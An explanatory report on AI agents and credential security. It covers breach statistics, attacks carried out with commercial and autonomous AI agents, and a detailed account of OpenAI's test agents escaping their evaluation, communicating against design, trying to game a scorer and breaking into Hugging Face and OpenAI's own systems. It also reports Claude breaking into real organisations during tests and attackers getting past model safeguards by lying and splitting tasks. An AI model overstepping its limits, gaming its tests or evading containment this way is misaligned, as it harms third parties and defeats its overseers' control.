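# AI agents at scale and cybersecurity: whether attackers or defenders gain, and how to secure agents that hold credentials

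## Agents, credentials and the claim that security has changed

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent picks a step, takes it, checks the result and carries on, sometimes for hours and often with nobody watching. Deployed agents are those that organisations run to do work such as sorting mail, writing software and keeping records. They need accounts, some equivalent of a password, and permission to change things, much as an employee does. Attack agents are those that criminals, intelligence services or security testers use to break into systems.

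Security specialists disagree about what happens as both kinds spread. Some think the combination changes security so much that defences that used to be adequate no longer are. Others see familiar break-ins, done faster and more cheaply. The question already matters in practice, because in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Much of the disagreement is about credentials, meaning anything that proves the right to enter a system, so an example of one agent using them will help.

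### One task, four credentials

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, Ana works in sales at a firm that makes laboratory equipment, and a customer writes to say that it has moved. Ana asks her agent to find the letter, check the new address against the signed contract amendment in the firm's file store, and correct the customer record.

Ana logs in each morning with a password, plus a code from her phone in case someone else has learned the password. The agent should never see either. It uses four other credentials.

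One of these credentials lets Ana's agent use a model that her firm pays for. The agent is a program that runs at her firm, but the model runs on an AI company's computers. Whenever the program needs a decision, it sends the model the text so far and an API key, a long random string that identifies the firm's account. Programs use a service through its API, or application programming interface, much as people use it through its website. Many API keys work until somebody cancels them.

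To read the mail, the program presents a token, a digital pass that lets its holder act within set limits, usually until an expiry time. Ana authorised this weeks ago, when the mail service asked whether the agent could read her messages and she clicked "Allow". That click was a delegation, which gave the agent the right to act for her. The exchange follows a standard named OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes OAuth as the primary method for authorising agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common connector between models and outside services. Each token has a scope, the list of actions and data it permits. Ana's covers reading mail but not sending it. It expires after an hour or so, and a longer-lived refresh token lets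 the program fetch a new one without asking her again.

The file store issues a token in the same way. The customer database is older and doesn't support this, so the IT department gave the agent a separate account with its own API key. An account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person is called a non-human identity. When the agent corrects the address, the database log records that account, not Ana, unless someone has linked the two.

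| Step | Credential | What the step needs | What the credential permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to do | API key for the model | A few dozen requests | Any use of the firm's account with the AI company |
| Read the letter | Mail token | One message | Every message in Ana's mailbox |
| Check the amendment | File-store token | One document | Every file Ana can open |
| Correct the address | API key for the agent's own account | One field in one record | Every field in every customer record |

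The problem is the gap between the last two columns. Security people try to prevent it with the rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task needs. This is tedious but possible for a payroll program, because it does the same thing every month and an administrator can list the permissions in advance. Ana's agent might have to open any customer's record tomorrow, depending on what she asks and what the agent finds as it works. Booth and colleagues ask industry, as an open question, how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A common and easy answer is to give the agent standing access, which means granting everything it could plausibly need and leaving that access on between tasks.

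Keys and tokens of this ordinary kind also work for whoever holds them. An outsider who copies the file-store token can read Ana's files from another continent. An outsider can also mislead the agent that holds the token, without copying it, by planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as the customer's letter. This is called prompt injection.

Either way, an intruder seldom stops at the first system. Suppose one of Ana's colleagues once saved an administrator's password in a shared spreadsheet. A thief who holds Ana's file-store token finds the spreadsheet, signs in as the administrator, and enters systems that neither Ana nor her agent had any reason to use. Moving from the first system entered to others is called lateral movement, and a credential's reach is everything it opens, directly or through further credentials found on the way. Intruders also move between companies.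 *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the yearly findings of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes attackers who broke into software suppliers, took keys and access tokens, and used them to enter the suppliers' customers and steal data in bulk. An intruder doesn't need a clever exploit to gain stronger rights once inside, which is called privilege escalation. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), 83% of privilege escalation cases in the data behind Verizon's annual breach study involved no software flaw, and instead relied on excessive permissions, sloppy settings and other people's credentials.

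### A new regime, or old attacks at higher speed

The claim that agents have changed security is really three claims. Each could be true without the others.

**Attackers can run skilled labour in parallel.** A serious intrusion used to need a person who could look at an unfamiliar network, form a guess, test it and try something else if it failed. Such people are scarce and work on one thing at a time. A model that can do part of their job can run as a thousand copies for the price of the computing. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the present a turning point largely for this reason. It argues that AI can save more steps and time in scouting a target, finding a flaw or deceiving an employee than in checking alerts, coordinating several teams or installing a patch without breaking a hospital's booking system. The National Academies expect attackers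 to gain in the near term and think defenders may gain later. Many people dispute the near-term forecast, but skilled attack work is getting cheaper to multiply whichever side gains.

**Organisations give many agents broad standing access.** Most of the evidence comes from vendor surveys. Palo Alto Networks, which sells identity-security products, surveyed 2,930 security decision-makers. Its *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) found that organisations open only 39% of their privileged access on request and for a limited time. Most still rely on access that stays open. Respondents estimated that 40% of their AI agents could already access organisational data, a category that includes customer details and financial records. Nine in ten agreed that agents should operate under least privilege. But when asked how their organisation defines a "privileged identity", only 15% picked the definition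 that covers machine identities with access to sensitive data, and nearly everyone else chose one built around people. At most of these firms, Ana's agent, which can rewrite every customer record, would therefore escape the checks meant for powerful accounts. While 91% believed they could quickly contain a compromised agent, fewer than half reported monitoring agents' behaviour or revoking their credentials (making them stop working before they expire). These figures are self-reported, but they mostly don't flatter the respondents, so there is less reason to doubt them.

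**Each change makes the other worse.** This claim would justify the word "regime", because without it there are only more attacks and more to protect. A stray key to a forgotten test server was never worth an expert's time because it probably led nowhere. If an agent can follow up ten thousand such keys overnight, they become worth trying even if few lead anywhere. Excessive access that was harmless while nobody had time to explore it then becomes a risk. A deployed agent also gives an intruder a capable tool that is already inside the system and signed in.

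The interaction is supported more by reasoning than by direct evidence. The best example in the breach reports of 2026 is a credential-stealing program named QUIETVAULT. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes how QUIETVAULT checked infected machines for AI command-line tools that the owner had installed, then gave those tools ready-made prompts to search for configuration files. Mandiant also reports malware using victims' own AI tools in this way to find and steal tokens for GitHub, where programmers store code, and for NPM, from which they download it. But the prompts were fixed in advance, and an ordinary search script could have done much of the same job, so the example is stronger evidence that attackers are trying the idea than that it helps them.

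The rival view is that these problems are old. Thieves have stolen passwords and keys for decades, intruders have always moved from machine to machine, and security teams complained about over-privileged service accounts long before language models were attached to them. On this view, AI speeds up known techniques and adds few new ones. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that under 2.5% of the AI-assisted attacker actions in Verizon's data used uncommon techniques. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from "fundamental human and systemic failures". If so, the remedies are ones security teams already know but apply imperfectly: keeping a list of the systems they run, patching them, requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in, trimming permissions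 and watching the logs. Verizon's announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that "these fundamentals still hold", and the Center for Internet Security, which publishes a widely used list of such measures, summarizes the lesson as "Refinement, Not Revolution".

Governments have so far taken something from both camps. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, published joint guidance on adopting agents with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance applies established security practice strictly, telling organisations to fit agents into their existing security model and withhold broad access to sensitive data and critical systems. Ideally, agents should get only low-risk work, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue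 new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. But the agencies also concede, according to CyberScoop, that existing frameworks do not yet cover some risks specific to agents.

### Breaches, identities and leaked secrets: the baseline

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, drawn from the cases of police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. Software flaws were the entry point in 31% of them. Credential abuse was the entry point in 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). This was the first time in the report's 19 years that flaws had come out ahead, but part of the drop in credential abuse comes from a change in how Verizon classifies cases, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026).

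Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers only break-ins the company investigated itself, shows a similar pattern. Of the 2025 cases where investigators could establish how the attackers got in, 32% began with an exploit and 9% with stolen credentials, down from 16% in 2024.

Both figures describe only the first step of a breach. Credentials still matter because intruders who come in through a flaw then use them to move around. The Center for Internet Security reports that credential abuse occurred at some point in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied, three times the share that began that way.

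Mandiant's categories also leave out some credential abuse, so the 9% for stolen credentials is better read as a minimum. That category typically covers cases where the first sign of trouble is an intruder signing in with a valid login. Break-ins that start from another intruder's foothold (10%) or from a compromised supplier (5%) are counted separately, however the intruder got that foothold. So is phishing by telephone (11%). In one campaign in the first half of 2025, callers talked employees into authorising an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate business application, which then had access to the company's data. The victims clicked "Allow", just as Ana did, and the attackers gained delegated access, but Mandiant counts this as voice phishing.

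Attackers also buy and sell stolen credentials, a trade that statistics on initial entry capture poorly. Brokers package stolen logins and sell them to ransomware gangs, which can then focus on lateral movement and extortion, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak had suffered it within 95 days of the attack.

All these figures are a sound baseline for the period before capable attack agents were widely available. Verizon's cases run from November 2024 to October 2025 and Mandiant's through December 2025, and Verizon says its data predate the latest frontier models. The figures are therefore weak evidence that such agents change nothing, though people who argue that security has not changed sometimes cite them for this.

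The leading count of non-human identities comes from a vendor, Palo Alto Networks. It reports an average of 109 machine identities for every human one, 79 of them AI agents, and its respondents expected the number of agents to grow by 85% within a year. The total is believable, since service accounts, certificates and keys pile up in any large network and few people clear them out. The number of agents is harder to believe. Taken literally, it means that a firm with 1,000 staff would have 79,000 agents. Perhaps respondents counted every short-lived copy of an agent as a separate identity, or perhaps a few very large deployments pulled up the average. It seems safe to conclude that non-human identities far outnumber staff and that agents are a growing share of them, but the exact ratio is too doubtful to support an argument.

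Programmers accidentally leave secrets (keys, tokens or passwords) in code and then publish it. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools to catch such leaks, found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025. That is 34% more than in 2024 and up from about 11 million in 2021. The count is more reliable than a survey because machines can detect leaked secrets, but it measures exposure, not break-ins.

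Public commits grew faster than leaks in the same year, rising by about 43% to 1.94 billion, so leaks per thousand commits fell slightly, from nearly 16 to about 15. But attackers can search all public commits, so the lower rate doesn't matter to them. Commits written with AI help leaked secrets about twice as often, which may be because of the tools or because less experienced programmers rely on them. Leaks of keys for AI services, like the one Ana's agent uses to pay for its model, grew much faster than leaks of secrets in general. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 of these keys in 2025, up 81% on the year before.

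## Attacks carried out with AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Verizon's and Mandiant's breach figures stop in late 2025, so anyone who wants to know what attack agents have done since then has to look at individual cases. The best documented run from a spying campaign in September 2025 to a failed attack on Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2026. In each of them a person decided to attack somebody, or at least switched on a system built for attacking. (The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a different matter, because the agents there belonged to a company that was testing them.)

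### Spies and thieves using commercial models

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first widely discussed case on 13 November 2025. It had caught a group using Claude to break into other organisations, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* reports around 30 targets. They included technology and finance companies, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, according to CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* (2025), and several of the break-ins succeeded.

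Anthropic reported that the agents did 80–90% of the work, sending requests far faster than people could, while humans directed them at critical points. The operators got Claude to cooperate by lying about who they were and splitting the attack into small tasks, none of which looked like part of a break-in on its own.

Forrester describes a loop in which the campaign's agents collected credentials, tested them and used the ones that worked to get further in. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, including credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a smaller obstacle for credentials than for most other false findings, since a login attempt shows at once whether a password works.

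Anthropic could see all this because it happened on its service, but the targets saw much less. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the attackers did their early research and wrote their exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) through the AI service, where the victims' security teams could not see them.

In the next large case, the security company Gambit Security found that a lone attacker had used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to attack the Mexican government from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The attacker started with the tax authority. Gambit Security counts about 195 million exposed identities and roughly 150 gigabytes of stolen tax, civil registry and voter records.

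Claude Code generated and ran roughly 75% of the commands executed remotely on the victims' machines, according to TechRadar, though that figure is weak evidence of who made the decisions. The attacker also wrote more than 1,000 prompts in about seven weeks, or some 20 a day, which suggests close human supervision. AI may have saved the attacker more work in reading data than in running commands. The attacker's own program sent data from 305 servers to OpenAI's model, which returned 2,597 written reports on what the servers held. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* relays the investigators' view that this would typically take a team of analysts. The attacker seems to have relied more on software flaws than on credentials to get in, as Gambit recovered 20 exploits tailored to 20 catalogued flaws.

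Gambit knows what the attacker asked for because the attacker's conversation logs with Claude were publicly accessible online. The logs are good evidence of the method, but the losses are less certain, and even the number of victims varies between sources. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* reports nine government organisations, based on Gambit's technical report of April 2026, while Gambit's funding announcement gives ten, plus a financial institution.

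Gambit also reported a series of card thefts by one operator. Agents helped the operator automate more than 100 attacks, compromise 27 organisations and steal over 600,000 credit-card records, according to *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

### Campaigns with less supervision

In September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described a campaign from the second quarter of the year in which the operator had less to do. An attacker apparently seeking money broke into one organisation's cloud systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that, from there, the attacker assembled a group of agents using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions, including playbooks for scanning and for collecting credentials. The attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours, according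 to CyberInsider. In that time the agents took thousands of credentials belonging to third parties, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

Once the agents were running, they fixed their own errors and switched internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the first victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate. A person still picked the method and supplied the playbooks. Google said at the time that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets.

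Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Google reported an attack that its analysts believe was the first in which no human took part at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system used, which Google's researchers named exploit_agent. It watches widely used software for security updates, compares the code before and after each one, identifies the flaw that the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it against computers that have not yet installed the update. Comments in the code led the analysts to infer that the operators speak Russian, but they did not name a group or a state. The targets appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites.

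Google's evidence came from a server the operators had left exposed. It held data stolen from victims, so some of the attacks worked, but Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many. It also held scripts for guessing passwords and for exploring a network from inside. Files like these are good evidence of what someone built a system to do, but weaker evidence that it ran without human intervention, which is the part of Google's finding that made the headlines.

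Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reported a less successful case, in which an opportunist in the Chinese city of Zhuhai used an agent that picked its own targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* quotes Unit 42 as saying that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". But the autonomous attacks failed, according to Braincap, a technology blog. The agent identified web forms as a possible way to upload malicious files, but the forms required a login that it could not get past. Meanwhile, the man was running campaigns by hand against more than 460 systems, and some of those campaigns succeeded.

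Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* covers seven incidents by three actors, including this operator. In one, a campaign in Taiwan, the attackers took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. In another, attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, to run automated extortion against databases. Tenable says the common entry point was weak identity and login controls, such as poor passwords and badly configured single sign-on. Tenable sells a product that finds such weaknesses, which gives it a reason to emphasize them, but the failures in Zhuhai are consistent with its finding.

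### Two weeks at Perplexity

The attack on Perplexity is unusual because there are records from both the victim and the attacker. Perplexity had its own logs, and during the attack its security team found the attacker's server, which held more than 10,000 files that anyone could browse.

The attacker wanted credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out AI models from several companies, to gain access to two of the newest frontier models, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). The attraction may have been that such credentials let an attacker run a strong model at someone else's expense and under someone else's name.

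Between 24 and 28 October, the attacker opened a few throwaway accounts and used them for light probing. On 2 November, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of roughly 60 a second, with peaks above 200. Two smaller bursts, of about 9,300 and 12,700 requests, followed the next day and lasted 15 minutes each. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that the agent tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch internal addresses that provide cloud credentials, guessed at the names of stored files that might contain secrets, and asked for administrator rights and other customers' data. Whenever Perplexity's limits slowed one account, the agent switched to another. It used more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxies, which are relay computers that hide where a request comes from.

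None of this worked, because Perplexity's servers checked every outgoing address and every request for permission. Amazon's logs recorded 3,681 failed attempts to open files over 14 hours. The probing stopped within a week of the first big burst.

According to files on the attacker's server, the agent used Cairn, a free framework for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find their flaws. The operator sets a goal, and Cairn stores what the agents learn as a growing network of facts, which it uses to assign new tasks. In one campaign, a single worker agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at once. Perplexity also found that the agent had marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, and that later tasks used 19 of them as starting points for something else. Google has separately seen Cairn used against a US aerospace organisation.

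The same files showed that the attacker had got into two other companies, which Perplexity warned but did not name. At one of them, the agent found a customer's OAuth token that had been deleted from the code but remained in the repository's history and still worked. The agent used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace. This is much better evidence than QUIETVAULT that the two trends make each other worse, because an agent with time to search through old code found a forgotten credential with broad access. However, the agent never got the Bedrock access it was after, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026).

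### Government warnings in November 2026

Within about two weeks in November, agencies in four countries described attacks of this kind. The Swiss figures are the most specific. Florian Schütz, who directs the country's National Cyber Security Centre, told the public broadcaster SRF of five confirmed attacks with AI agents, four of them successful. Three were aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water suppliers, and two of those three succeeded, but without causing major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) adds that the agency has not named the victims and that nobody knows who the attackers are. It also reports that two days before the interview, the agency had written that the agents succeeded in every case known at that point, and that it has not explained the change.

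Italy's national incident response team reported cases it had observed itself in which agents broke into many systems within a few hours by combining software flaws, bad settings and stolen credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that it had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. It lists old weaknesses, including credentials left in code repositories and services with a default password or no password.

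India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, reported financial losses from attacks in which attackers changed business records or approval settings at banks, financial firms and their service providers, and the victims' own payment systems then paid out as usual. CERT-In did not say how much was lost, but *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites another Indian agency that puts losses from attacks on banks and fintech companies in the tens of millions of rupees. CERT-In also reported that agents shortened the time from first access to final damage "from days to a few hours" in one campaign against Indian targets. In separate investigations, it found agents using valid credentials and legitimate administrative functions to move deeper into networks. It is less clear how much of the payment fraud agents carried out,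 because CERT-In calls those attacks "AI-assisted", which could also describe someone asking a chatbot for help.

Cairn, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX appear repeatedly in these warnings. On 30 October Google and Mandiant had published a guide to defending against them, *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), after attackers used frameworks of this kind in intrusions. The Swiss agency says the number of AI attack tools freely accessible online has nearly doubled since October, but nobody knows how many of them are being used.

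### Who saw the attacks, and how

Nearly every detailed account comes from a company that gains from public concern about AI attacks, or from showing that it handled one well.

| Case | What ran without a person | How it came to light | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, about 30 targets | 80–90% of the work | The AI company's view of its own service | Anthropic, which sells the model |
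| Mexican government | About 75% of remote commands | Chat logs that the attacker left online | Gambit, a security company |
| Credential theft in under six hours | Troubleshooting and changes of address | Investigation of a break-in | Google, which sells incident response |
| exploit_agent | Every stage, in Google's judgement | A server that the attackers left exposed | Google, which sells AI defence |
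| Perplexity | Almost everything after the goal was set | The target's logs and the attacker's exposed server | Perplexity, whose own agent product raised the alarm |
| Switzerland | No figure given | Victims came forward | A government agency |

The commercial interest is sometimes explicit. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the November findings alongside an introduction to Google's AI defence product. Gambit retold the Mexican case when it announced that it had raised $61 million. Anthropic, by contrast, was reporting the misuse of its own product, which is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the product is.

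The companies' interests are more likely to affect which cases they publish and what they call them than to make them invent findings. Some of their findings go against those interests. Anthropic reported that Claude invented credentials, and John Hultquist, the chief analyst of the Google group that announced an era of autonomous attacks, told Matthews that attackers mostly "aren't using new groundbreaking methods" and still go after known problems that nobody has fixed. Reports often call a case a "first." CYFIRMA calls the 2025 espionage campaign the first widely verified case of a largely autonomous one, and a year later Google's analysts called exploit_agent a different first. Both claims can be right because they use different definitions.

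The percentages in the table also measure different things. Anthropic estimated a share of the work, Gambit estimated a share of commands, and Google judged whether any human was involved. They therefore can't be compared to show that autonomy rose from 75% to 100%.

The way the cases came to light is a bigger problem than commercial interest, because it determines which attackers anyone hears about. In three of the six cases (the Mexican government, exploit_agent and Perplexity), investigators learned most of what they know because an attacker left logs or a server open to the internet. More careful attackers are missing from the record. Attackers who avoid commercial AI services by downloading a model and running it privately are increasingly missing too. Forrester wrote in 2025 that only AI vendors had enough visibility into how attackers use models, and vendors can't monitor models run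 this way. The Hacker News' September report mentions a China-linked group suspected of running a model inside cloud systems it had broken into, and exploit_agent used locally hosted models alongside commercial ones.

### Speed, cost and skill

The evidence is strongest on speed. A Mandiant investigation, the Italian team's observations and CERT-In's before-and-after comparison all describe large amounts of work done in hours. CERT-In's comparison is the most useful because the other two lack an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without agents. Criminals were collecting credentials in bulk with ordinary scripts well before 2025, and a competent one might have collected thousands in six hours, but those scripts did not notice errors, repair them and carry on.

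Fast attacks are also noisy. Otto reports that the tools leave conspicuous traces, and tens of thousands of requests to a company in 13 minutes are hard to miss. Much of the tools' output is also poor. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

In these cases, one person did work that used to need several, often with free software. There is little information on how much the attacks cost. An unconfirmed figure of about $25 per company scanned has circulated for the card thefts, but that would cover only the scanning, not the theft. The operator needed more than 100 attacks to compromise 27 organisations, or roughly four attempts per success. The full cost would also include scanning any companies the agents passed over and the operator's own time.

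The attackers' skill is harder to judge. The person who robbed the Mexican government operated at a scale that people associate with intelligence services, but left the chat logs in public. The operators of exploit_agent and the attacker at Perplexity were just as careless with their servers. This carelessness suggests that agents let people carry out attacks beyond their own skill. But it is also how investigators found them, so more careful attackers may be missing from the record. The man in Zhuhai is a useful check on the first explanation, because he was skilled enough to break into systems by hand, while his agent was not good enough to break in.

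### Why the cases give no rate

Nobody counts attacks by agents, so the published cases can't show what share of attacks involve agents or how often those attacks succeed.

The 80% success rate in the Swiss figures is almost no guide to how often attacks succeed, because successful attacks are probably more likely to be reported. A company that finds an intruder in its systems has a reason to call the national agency, while a company whose login page blocked an agent may not know it happened. If victims reported every successful attack but only one failed attack in a hundred, four reported successes and one reported failure would represent 4 successes in 104 attacks, or about 4%. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the true one could be higher or lower. The data on the card thefts do include a count of attempts, but only for a single operator.

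Even recognising an agent is difficult. According to the Italian bulletin, each action looks like normal traffic on its own, and only the timing, origin, volume and order of actions reveal an agent. Investigators can therefore miss agents that work slowly or mistake a fast conventional script for an agent.

The British statement is the best evidence that such attacks are becoming more common, because it compares an agency's recent caseload with its earlier one. Warnings from Italy, India and Switzerland in the same month make a real increase likely. The size of the increase is unknown, and part of it may come from better recognition of the attacks. The Swiss agency received all five of its cases within a few days, less than a month after Google and Mandiant had told defenders what to look for.

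## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The agents under test escaped their test environment, reached the internet, and broke into the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. Like Ana's agent, they were working for the company that deployed them, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

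### Hundreds of agents with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI writes in an August technical report that 198 of the tasks have not been solved by any model in its tests, and some of these are probably impossible. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, carried out most of the attack. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards to find the limits of their abilities.

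OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the AI testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. These agents usually had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

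The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the strings. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented such a check, so the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face may have been trying to get around a check that did not exist. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

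### Shared credentials and exposed tokens

The agents needed software packages, which OpenAI let many separate workloads download from an internal server with one shared credential. Sharing a credential saves effort, but it makes it hard to tell which agent did what, and if a flaw gives one holder extra privileges, every other holder gets them too. On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a software flaw to gain administrator rights over the server.

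OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, so its link to the attack is indirect. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents could communicate and reach the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended, and removing the credential would not undo any habits the model learned while it worked. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings when its proper tools didn't work.

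The agents used other people's credentials to attack Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the site, and shared them with the other agents. GitGuardian has counted millions of leaked secrets of this kind. By combining such tokens with software flaws, the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face production server on 11 July. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers.

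Most of what followed was lateral movement. The agents collected credentials stored on the servers for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, private network and staff messaging. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers that run as one system. Hugging Face had its own shared credential, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes as having full administrator rights. That would help to explain the speed.

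The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, according to Fortune (2026), and whenever an agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

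Agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. The same day, agents running on another unreleased model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Cancelling credentials one at a time does little to stop an intruder who has such a key, because the intruder can issue more.

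### Two months of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet and used exposed Hugging Face tokens | An OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI server | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it went down late on 4 July | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed hacking tests |
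| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and found the 14 tokens | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Read secrets inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | – | The companies linked their two investigations |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

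Hugging Face reacted much faster than OpenAI. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, two days after they entered production. OpenAI took nine days from that point to learn that its own agents were involved.

Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from its logs. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was, and it reported the attack to the police. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's test agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. This was the first strong sign that both companies were investigating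 the same incident.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists several missed signals, and the one on 27 June is the hardest to excuse. Staff traced a monitoring tool's alert to agents that were communicating and using an internal server to move through the network, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

The response on 5 July was better, since OpenAI took the server offline and told the software's maker about the flaw. But hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the communication between agents was. They seem to have treated the episode as a compromised server to repair, when they also had agents likely to try again.

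OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That warning might not have prevented the breach, because the alert in June also reached people, and they let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into the incident.

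### Break-ins by other developers' agents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 141,006 test runs, there were three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to escape.

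Claude mostly used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. In the most damaging incident, it attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, took credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get into more of the company's systems.

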